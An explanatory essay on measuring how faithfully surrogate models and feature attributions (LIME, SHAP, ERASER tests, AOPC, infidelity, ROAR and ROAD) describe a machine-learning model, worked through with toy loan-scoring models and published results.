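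Label agreement also counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as a gross error. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, extracted a tree from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The tree chose the same action as the network, stopping or continuing, in about 90 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreements came where the network rated the two actions almost equally. A fidelity of 90 per cent is less worrying when most disagreements are near-ties, and an evaluator who has the network's scores can check whether they are.

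### The choice of inputs

Whether model B is a good surrogate for model A depends on the inputs used to compare them. On the four inputs that occur in the bank's data, the two models give identical scores, so label agreement is 100 per cent and R² is 1. The results are worse if the evaluator uses all eight possible inputs and counts each equally. Model A adds 0.5 for a job, a letter or both, whereas model B adds 0.25 for each, so B scores 0.25 too low on the four inputs with exactly one of them. If the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.5, the labels differ for the two of those four without a home, whom A scores at 0.6 and B at 0.35. Label agreement therefore falls to 75 per cent. The squared errors sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations of A's scores from their average sum to 0.555, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.555, or about 0.55.

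The result also depends on the measure of fidelity. Adding 0.125 to all of model B's scores gives the linear surrogate with the highest possible R² on the eight inputs, about 0.77. But label agreement drops to 62.5 per cent, because an applicant with only a home now scores 0.525 and gets the loan.

A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the distribution of inputs it was measured on. For a report on how the bank treated last year's applicants, the real data are the right choice, and model B is a perfect surrogate for model A. If the bank stops asking for letters, some applicants will now have a job and no letter, and model B will wrongly predict how model A scores them.

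Fidelity changes more with the inputs in some cases than in others. Craven extracted the lift tree using downward traffic only, and its fidelity was 89.4 per cent on such traffic, 90.8 per cent on mixed traffic and 91.9 per cent when upward traffic doubled. Eshbaugh's results on California house prices were less stable. A linear surrogate fitted on the middle 80 per cent of the income range had an R² of about 0.65 there, but only 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. On the highest-income tenth, R² stayed near 0.65, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, so the network's accuracy there could not be inferred from the surrogate's.

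A surrogate's fidelity also depends on the inputs used to build it. TREPAN normally generates queries that resemble the training data. When Craven made it draw them uniformly from all possible inputs, fidelity on real test examples fell clearly in three of six tasks. A small tree can make only a few splits, and uniform sampling leads it to use some of them on inputs that rarely occur.

### Local surrogates and the width of the neighbourhood

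For a local surrogate, the evaluator also has to decide which inputs count as near the one being explained. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. LIME splits the input into features, creates many copies with some features replaced, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, whose coefficients serve as the attribution. The fit weights each copy by exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original input and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A smaller σ concentrates the weight on the closest copies.

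For model A and the applicant with all three features, *D*² is the number of features reset to the baseline. A common default for σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 1.30 here. The table gives the resulting weights if every combination is equally likely to be sampled and the fit is an ordinary weighted regression, without LIME's small penalty on large coefficients.

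| Width σ | Job | Letter | Home | R² within the weighted neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (half the default) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, almost all the weight falls on copies missing at most one feature, and removing the job alone doesn't change the prediction. In a wider one, more of the copies are already missing the letter, and removing the job from those lowers the prediction by 0.5. As the width grows, the attribution moves from the leave-one-out weights, (0, 0, 0.3), to the Shapley values, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). R² can't be used to decide which width is right, because each R² value describes a different neighbourhood.

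Real models show the same sensitivity. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a classifier of wines and found that raising σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. At 0.1 every feature's coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight in the fit was on the wine being explained, leaving almost no other data to learn from. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that even the sign of a coefficient can change with the width, so a feature can count for a prediction at one setting and against it at another. The paper recommends large widths to avoid vanishing coefficients, but these make the explanation less local.

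### The LEAF measurements and later work

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built a tool called LEAF to evaluate LIME and SHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which they converted into a linear surrogate to test both methods in the same way. Local fidelity is how well the surrogate's labels match the model's on synthetic points near the explained input. It is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's positive labels that are right with the share of the model's positives that it finds. Local concordance is 1 minus the difference between the model's and the surrogate's prediction scores at the explained input, when the explanation keeps only its few most important features.

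In one example, a random forest gave a person a score of 0.72 for being a frequent caffeine user. With four features kept, LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP only 0.375, but SHAP had the higher local concordance, at 0.949 against 0.78 for LIME. Amparore and colleagues warn that local fidelity may favour LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood that the metric uses. On the same dataset, LIME reached high local fidelity for linear models, logistic models and random forests, but both methods did very poorly on a neural network and a support vector classifier.

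The average error over a neighbourhood can hide a larger error near the input being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on synthetic data with two features and fitted surrogates around 50 inputs on which the network was almost undecided. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the explained input. The distant points dominated the average because 78.3 per cent of the test points lay in the outermost region, where the error was 0.0437, and 4.3 per cent lay close to the input. Burger recommends reporting the error at the input and near it as well as overall.

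Synthetic neighbourhoods can also contain impossible cases. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73 per cent of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. With a different set of six features, LIME's sampler rarely produced impossible values, but a detector flagged 36 per cent of the samples as unusual, compared with 10 per cent of real records. A surrogate can match the model well on such points without revealing much about how the model treats real people.

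High fidelity does not determine the weights a surrogate gives to features either. In the six-feature test, Burger shuffled features among similar records before fitting the surrogates. The top-ranked feature changed in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when Burger only drew a new sample, yet the error on real neighbouring records barely changed.

A fair comparison between methods uses the same test inputs for each. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a rival to LIME, scores each surrogate on held-out points, but draws them from each method's own neighbourhood. A method with an easier neighbourhood could get a higher R² without producing a better surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible tree-shaped neural network, but still list the width among the settings users must tune.

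### Common errors

High agreement may only reflect that one label is common. Model A approves six of the eight inputs, so a surrogate that always predicts "lend" agrees with it 75 per cent of the time, as often as model B does. Calculating agreement separately for each class distinguishes the two. Model B matches both of A's refusals and four of its six approvals, while the constant surrogate matches every approval and no refusal. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this per-class calculation as a remedy for unbalanced data. Evaluators can also measure improvement over a stated reference, as R² does with the average score. Burger calls this skill and computes it as 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the reference's. The surrogates near the undecided inputs had an average skill, relative to a constant prediction, of 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the input.

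Another error is to score a surrogate on the inputs used to fit it. A table that stored the model's output for each of those inputs would score perfectly and might fail on everything else. Craven therefore required test examples that TREPAN had not used and that came from the real distribution of the data. In his experiments, when TREPAN could learn only from the training examples, without generating queries, its trees for heart disease and promoters grew until they covered the training set completely, but their fidelity on test examples often fell as they grew.

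Matching outputs also do not show that the surrogate works like the original, as the two programs for model A illustrated. This holds even when researchers build the simpler model from the original's internal parts. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to close brackets in the right order. They then compressed some of the internal values to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, it often gave different answers from the original, which remained almost perfect, so someone who studied only the compressed model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

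## Testing an explanation by changing the input

Testing an attribution or a rationale, unlike testing a surrogate, requires running the original model on altered inputs. The common procedure is to choose some features according to the explanation, replace their values with a baseline, run the model, and compare the change in score with the change the explanation implies.

In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the model's score for the input *x*. The input *x*∖*S* is *x* with the features in the set *S* reset to the baseline, and *x*[*S*] is *x* with all features except those in *S* reset. For a classifier, *f* always gives the score of the class the model predicted for the original input, even if the model predicts a different class for the altered input.

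### Tests of a rationale

The two best-known tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*∖*S*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*[*S*])

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the named features, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support the prediction, so a lower score is better. Either score is negative if the model became more confident after the change.

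The table gives both for model A and the applicant with a job, a letter and a home, who scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 0 | 0.3 |
| Home | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Job and letter | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Job and home | 0.3 | 0 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0 |

"Home" does better than "job" on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Removing the job doesn't change the score because the letter can replace it, but the score stays at 0.6 with the job alone and only 0.4 with the home alone. The tests also disagree about two-feature rationales. "Job and letter" does better on comprehensiveness because removing it takes away both interchangeable features, while "job and home" does better on sufficiency because neither feature duplicates the other.

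The last row shows why an evaluator should compare only rationales of the same length. A rationale that includes every feature gets the best possible result on both tests but gives the reader no information about which features matter.

### Tests of a ranking

An evaluator can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping its highest-weighted features, but the result depends on how many are kept. Many tests instead remove features gradually and record the score after each step, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single number.

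*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses two curves to evaluate explanations of image classifiers. The deletion curve tests whether the prediction depends on the top-ranked features. It plots the model's score as pixels are removed, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve tests whether the top-ranked features are enough to restore the prediction. It starts from a blank or blurred image and plots the score as pixels are added in the same order. Here a good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

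The average drop over the removal steps is known as AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve":

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*∖*S*ₖ)], summed over *k* = 1 to *N*

Here *N* is the number of features and *S*ₖ contains the *k* highest-ranked ones. A higher score is better when evaluators remove the most important features first. If they remove the least important first, they get a stepwise version of sufficiency, and a lower score is better. The formula varies between papers. DeYoung and colleagues remove only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words). Like the original version of AOPC, they also count the unaltered input as a step with a drop of 0.

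Rankings for model A fall into three kinds because the job and the letter are interchangeable. The areas below come from joining the scores with straight lines.

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, job, letter | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.467 |
| Job, letter, home | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.433 |
| Job, home, letter | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.367 |

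The ranking "job, home, letter" is the worst by deletion and the best by insertion. AOPC and the deletion area always agree here because both summarise the same curve. Insertion follows the same logic as sufficiency. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in an online catalogue of evaluation methods that adding the most relevant features first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first.

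*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the original image, so its first steps test the model close to the input being explained, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far from it. This preference favors the paper's own method, which led on deletion. The paper also reports that concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. That reported difference gives evaluators a reason to publish both scores.

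Numerical features allow a gentler change than removal. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, include two tests that add random noise to some features and measure the average absolute change in the score:

prediction gap = E|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

E stands for the average over many noisy copies *x*′. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is computed by adding noise only to the *k* top-ranked features, and a large gap is better because it shows that the score is sensitive to them. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is computed by adding noise only to the other features, so a small gap is better. *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) applies both to a model that classifies people's movements, perturbing the points on the body that SHAP ranked highest or lowest. Because the formula uses absolute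 changes, a feature that held the score down also counts as important, whereas including it in a rationale would lower the rationale's comprehensiveness. Adding noise to words makes no sense, so *In-Context Explainers* (2023) removes words to compute the gaps for text.

The amount of noise can decide the result. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, describes a model that outputs 1 if the first of two features is above zero and ignores the second. The input is (2, 2), so an explanation that ranks the first feature higher is right. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it pushes the first feature below zero about three times in 100,000, so the right and wrong explanations both have a PGI of practically 0. With a standard deviation of 2, it does so 16 per cent of the time, and the right explanation scores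 higher. The paper found that estimates of PGI were unstable even with wide noise.

### Tests of the weights

The tests so far use only the order of the features. Two others check the sizes of the weights, so they are the relevant tests for choosing between (0, 0, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) for model A.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the weights as predictions of how much the score will change:

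infidelity = E[(*I*·*w* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

*I* lists the amount to subtract from each feature, and the evaluator draws *I* at random from a distribution of perturbations. *I*·*w* multiplies each amount by that feature's weight and adds up the results, which gives the predicted drop. The rest of the formula subtracts the actual drop and squares the difference. A lower score is better, and 0 means that every prediction was exact.

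For the applicant with all three features, resetting a feature subtracts 1 from it, so the predicted drop is the sum of the reset features' weights. If the evaluator resets one feature at a time, the leave-one-out weights predict each drop exactly, by definition. The Shapley values are wrong by 0.25 for both the job and the letter, so their infidelity is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0)/3, or about 0.042. If the evaluator resets the job and the letter together, the Shapley values predict the drop exactly, while the leave-one-out weights predict no drop when the output falls by 0.5, which gives them an infidelity of 0.25.

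| Groups of features reset, each equally likely | Shapley values | Leave-one-out weights |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.042 | 0 |
| Job and letter together | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every group of one or two | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Every group of one, two or three | 0.036 | 0.071 |

The choice of perturbation therefore reverses the verdict, and one reasonable choice produces a tie. Infidelity results generally depend on this choice. Yeh and colleagues prove that leave-one-out weights have the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, so we learn little about the model when they do best on that test. If the evaluator changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. If the evaluator resets every feature at once, any weights that add up to the total drop in the score count as perfect,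 including the absurd (0.8, 0, 0) for model A.

They also derive the Shapley values as the best weights for a particular distribution over groups. The formula for that distribution divides by zero for the group containing every feature, so the result depends on treating that group as a strict requirement that the weights add up to the full drop. Without that requirement, the third row of the table gives the distribution for three features, and (0.15, 0.15, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0.017, lower than that of both attributions.

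No set of weights can predict the effect of every removal from model A, because the job and the letter would each need a weight of 0, but their weights would have to sum to 0.5. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that the same contradiction arises in a related test for any model that needs only one of two features.

If income falls by 10,000, infidelity multiplies that change by the feature's weight, so the weight must be a rate per unit of income. Some methods instead give each feature's total contribution. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

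Faithfulness correlation makes a weaker demand. As *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines it, the evaluator resets many random groups of features, all of the same size, and computes

faithfulness correlation = corr(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*∖*S*), Σ *wᵢ* over the features *i* in *S*)

The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The test checks whether groups with larger total weights cause larger drops, but not whether the weights are the right size, so doubling all of them does not change the result. In practice, evaluators sample only some of the possible groups, which may make the estimate inaccurate, according to the paper.

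On model A, the correlation for both attributions is 1 when each group has one feature and −1 when each group has two. The pair "job and letter" causes the largest drop, 0.5, but both attributions give it the smallest total weight. The result is unusually extreme because there are only three groups and two distinct drops, but it still shows that any report of this test should state the group size.

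### Choosing the baseline

Sarpong and Commey list four usual baselines: a fixed point such as zero, the population average, values sampled from the training data, and a substitute suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

A baseline of zero is simple and repeatable, and it suits the bank's yes-or-no features. But resetting a feature that is already zero changes nothing. For an applicant without a home, the home feature would appear irrelevant in a removal test with this baseline, although not having a home lowered their score by 0.3. The same problem occurs with black pixels when the baseline is black.

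Sampling avoids this by replacing the feature with the value from another applicant, usually many times over, and averaging the scores. But the result then depends on how this applicant differs from others, so a feature that most applicants share counts for less. Suppose 80 per cent of past applicants had a job and a letter, and 20 per cent owned a home. Replacing the job and the letter with those of a random past applicant lowers model A's score by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, on average. Replacing the home lowers it by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Comprehensiveness is now higher for "home" than for "job and letter", whereas with a baseline of zero it was 0.3 for "home" and 0.5 for "job and letter". Replacing features with the population average gives the same numbers for model A, but it requires scoring an impossible applicant with 0.8 of a job.

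For images, Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for the insertion and deletion curves. When they inserted regions onto a plain canvas, a region's shape could mislead the classifier, which might classify an oval patch as a balloon. Starting from a heavily blurred image reduced this problem by avoiding sharp edges. For deletion, they replaced regions with a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues proposed removing whole squares rather than scattered pixels, whose neighbours carry almost the same information.

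For text, DeYoung and colleagues delete the tokens, which shortens the text and may break its grammar. Edin and colleagues replace them with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, so the other words keep their positions. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use the end-of-text marker for it.

All these substitutes can create inputs unlike any in the training data, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the feature's importance. The evaluator should at least choose a baseline that fits the claim being tested, and report it. For example, a bank should use zero to estimate what an applicant would have scored without a job, but sample values from its usual customers to show how the applicant differs from them.

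### How much to remove, and on which scale

An evaluator who removes a fixed number of features has to justify that number. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues selected as many top-ranked tokens as the average human rationale contained. This makes sense if the explanations are meant to replace human ones, but the model may not use as many words as people do. DFKI's catalogue lists another approach, which removes features until their combined weight passes a threshold. The number removed then adapts to each explanation, but it is larger when the weights are spread evenly than when they are concentrated.

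Stepwise removal avoids the choice but creates a problem with long inputs. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model usually relies on a few words in a long text. Once those are removed, the remaining steps hardly change the score, so averaging over all the steps makes good and bad rankings look more alike. Concentrating the percentages near the top of the ranking, as ERASER does, gives more weight to the highest-ranked features.

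The scale of the score also matters. ERASER uses probabilities, which are easy to read and stay between 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the logit, the number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. With two classes, the logit can be the log-odds.

Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.999, or log-odds of 6.9, and two features each contribute half of the log-odds. Removing the first feature lowers the log-odds to 3.45 but the probability only to 0.969. Removing the second as well lowers the probability to 0.5. On the probability scale, the feature removed first seems to matter far less than the one removed second, though both contribute equally to the log-odds.

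For two classes and a single altered input, the choice between probabilities and log-odds cannot change which of two rationales ranks higher, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does. The choice can change the results of tests that average over several steps or inputs, or that add up weights. Log-odds suit a model whose features add up on that scale, but they have no upper limit, so a few extremely confident predictions can dominate an average. Probabilities are better when the claim is about what a user of the model would see.

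### A random ranking as a control

A comprehensiveness of 0.2 could reflect a good explanation or a model that loses confidence whenever words are removed. To distinguish the two, DeYoung and colleagues ran the same tests on random rankings of the tokens and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows some of their results for classifiers built on the language model BERT, comparing random rankings with LIME and attention weights. The model computes attention weights to set how much each token contributes to its summary of the text.

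| Dataset | Test | LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Movie reviews | Sufficiency | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Comprehensiveness | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Sufficiency | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (comparing sentences) | Comprehensiveness | 0.437 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
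| e-SNLI (comparing sentences) | Sufficiency | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

LIME clearly beats the random rankings on all three datasets. Attention beats them on movie reviews but does almost the same as them on FEVER, and its sufficiency on e-SNLI is worse than random. Without the random rankings for comparison, an evaluator could not tell whether a sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI was good or bad.

Random rankings also show how much a method could improve on chance. For model A, the average AOPC over all six possible rankings is 0.422, while the best ranking reaches 0.467. A method that averaged 0.45 over many such applicants would score only 0.028 above random, but that is more than half of the possible improvement of 0.045. Beating a random ranking is a low bar. The DFKI catalogue also lists other simple methods for comparison, such as edge detectors, which highlight outlines in a picture without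 using the model.

### Why scores are hard to compare between models

A correct explanation of one model can score lower than a poor explanation of another, because the range of possible AOPC values depends on the model. The best and worst values for the applicant with all three features illustrate this.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.367 | 0.467 |
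| B | 0.517 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.367 | 0.700 |

Model D has the same range as model C. An AOPC of 0.467 is the best possible result for model A, but for model C the ranking "home, letter, job" gets the same score even though it puts the most important feature last. The worst ranking for model B scores higher than the best one for model A.

Edin and colleagues trace such differences to two causes. One is the number of features a model relies on. They compare two linear models with four features, using each model's exact weights as its explanation. The model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and the one with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has 0.90. The second looks better explained only because it depends mostly on one feature. The other cause is how the features combine. Removing one of two features changes the output little if the model needs only one of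 them, but a lot if it needs both. This limits the best possible comprehensiveness of the first kind of model. With the same coefficients, their "or" model could reach at most 0.6 and their "and" model 0.925.

They found the same problem in language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. They identified eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared raw scores across models.

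Their remedy, normalised AOPC, places each score within the range that is possible for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If removal starts with the most important feature, the best ranking now gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The score of 0.467 becomes 1 for model A and 0.3 for model C.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which is practical only for short inputs. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. With *N* features and *B* orders kept, this takes about *B* × *N*² runs of the model, compared with *N* for plain AOPC. A text of 100 tokens needs 100 runs without normalising and about 50,000 with *B* = 5. The 50,000 runs took around a minute for BERT on one A100 graphics processor. Keeping five orders was enough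 on most of their datasets, but models trained on AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000.

To see whether normalising mattered, they tested eight attribution methods on models based on four language-model architectures. They compared the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the five sets of longer texts, the correlation for rankings of attribution methods on the same model was between 0.81 and 0.99. For rankings of the models, it ranged from 0.25, for comprehensiveness on AG-News, to 1, for sufficiency on one dataset. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough to choose between methods for one model, but not to judge which model's explanations are more faithful.

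Large differences remained after normalising. The best method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model breaks an assumption many methods share, for instance that features act independently, but they did not test this.

Normalising can also exaggerate small mistakes. Model B adds 0.25 for the job and 0.3 for the home, so ranking the job above the home is a minor error. It lowers the raw AOPC only from 0.550 to 0.533, but it lowers the normalised AOPC from 1 to 0.5 because the upper and lower limits are only 0.033 apart. Reporting the limits next to the normalised score lets readers notice this.

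### Pruned language models

Testing whether a change to a model makes it harder to explain usually requires comparing models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) did this for pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from each of five language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Attention layers combine information from different words. They tested each version on eight datasets covering multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, sentiment and logical inference between sentences.

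At each stage, they explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens, using 200 examples per dataset. They averaged the results over three runs because both methods rely on random sampling.

Models often remained accurate after pruning. Removing 8 of Llama-2's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 74.2 per cent on a set of easy science questions and from 77.7 to 76.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions, but raised it from 62.3 to 71.7 per cent on one set of film reviews. However, the explanations often became less faithful, and their faithfulness could fluctuate considerably while accuracy stayed stable. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot be used as a proxy for faithfulness and recommend measuring both after pruning.

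That recommendation is sound, but the decline is harder to interpret because the study compares raw scores. If pruning makes a model spread its reliance over more words, or combine them differently, its highest possible comprehensiveness may fall even if LIME describes it as well as before. Edin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the pruning study, advise normalising scores even when two models differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Normalised scores for the original and pruned models would show how much of the decline came from worse explanations and how much from a change in the range of possible scores.

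In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. Two of their five measures tested faithfulness. One correlated weights with score changes, and the other removed features step by step. They found that explanation quality did not always follow the models' predictive performance and seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. Some of that dependence may come from the tests, because the number of features a model uses and the way it combines them also determine which scores are possible.

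## Checking whether a fidelity test can be trusted

A test that removes features and reruns the model always produces a number, even when that number has little to do with fidelity. The altered inputs may be so unlike the training data that the model's score falls for that reason alone. The test may also rate explanations higher for some other quality, such as how blurred a heatmap is.

### Inputs the model has never seen

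If an evaluator resets the job feature for the applicant who has all three features, the result is an applicant with a letter and a home but no job. The bank's records contain nobody like this, so the four models can fit those records equally well and still disagree about this applicant.

For model C the drop of 0.5 is informative, because C does depend on the job. But a network could match model A on every real applicant and still return 0.5 for a homeowner with only one of the job and the letter, because training didn't determine its output for such people. Removing either feature would then lower the score by 0.4. An evaluator would credit the job and the letter with a combined 0.8, although removing both lowers the score by only 0.5.

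Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem for photographs. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection, and it labelled 76.7 per cent of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each test image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and about 63 of the 76 points the original network lost were due to its unfamiliarity with such images.

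### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues added retraining to the test and called the result ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an explanation method, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the method's score. They tried 18 versions of these methods on three image collections. They also ran a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. For the two tests together, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

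Three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse. These were plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals while tracing the gradient back). All three had seemed to work when tested without retraining. An edge detector that ignores the model did at least as well as these methods. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed both the random ranking and the edge detector.

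The main objection is that ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. For example, a correct explanation of Model C ranks the job first, but if the bank deletes the job from its records and retrains, the new model can use the letter instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would count the unchanged accuracy against the explanation.

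Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They also recommend testing many levels of feature removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last of a set of interchangeable features is removed. This would show that the job and the letter matter jointly, but not which of them model C uses.

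To defend retraining, they built artificial data with 16 features:

*x* = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10

The label depends only on whether *z* is above zero. **a** and **d** are fixed lists of 16 numbers, *η* is random noise shared by all the features, and *ε* is separate noise for each feature. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so only four features depend on *z*. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other twelve features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

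I think this example supports the objections to ROAR as much as it supports ROAR. The model was a least-squares fit, which almost always gives some weight to the twelve other features, because they reveal the shared noise and the model can subtract that noise from the four informative features. The original model relied on those twelve features, which is why accuracy fell without retraining. ROAR instead measured which features were necessary for predicting accurately from the data.

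### Hiding the gaps

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and removing the object leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the patch to tell which side the object was on, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

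Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this leak in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but showed it only black-and-white masks of the pixels that an explanation had selected. For one method it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full photographs. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

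I(*C*; *x*′) = I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Here *C* is the class, *x*′ the altered image and *M* the mask, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second term only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. A uniform grey fill makes the mask easy to recover, so the last term is practically zero.

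Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the gaps by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and then adding a little noise. The four directly adjacent neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When missing pixels are next to each other, ROAD solves for their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a uniform fill and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes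 for ROAR.

The higher correlation is encouraging, but the two removal orders test different claims, and Rong and colleagues say perfect agreement might not be desirable.

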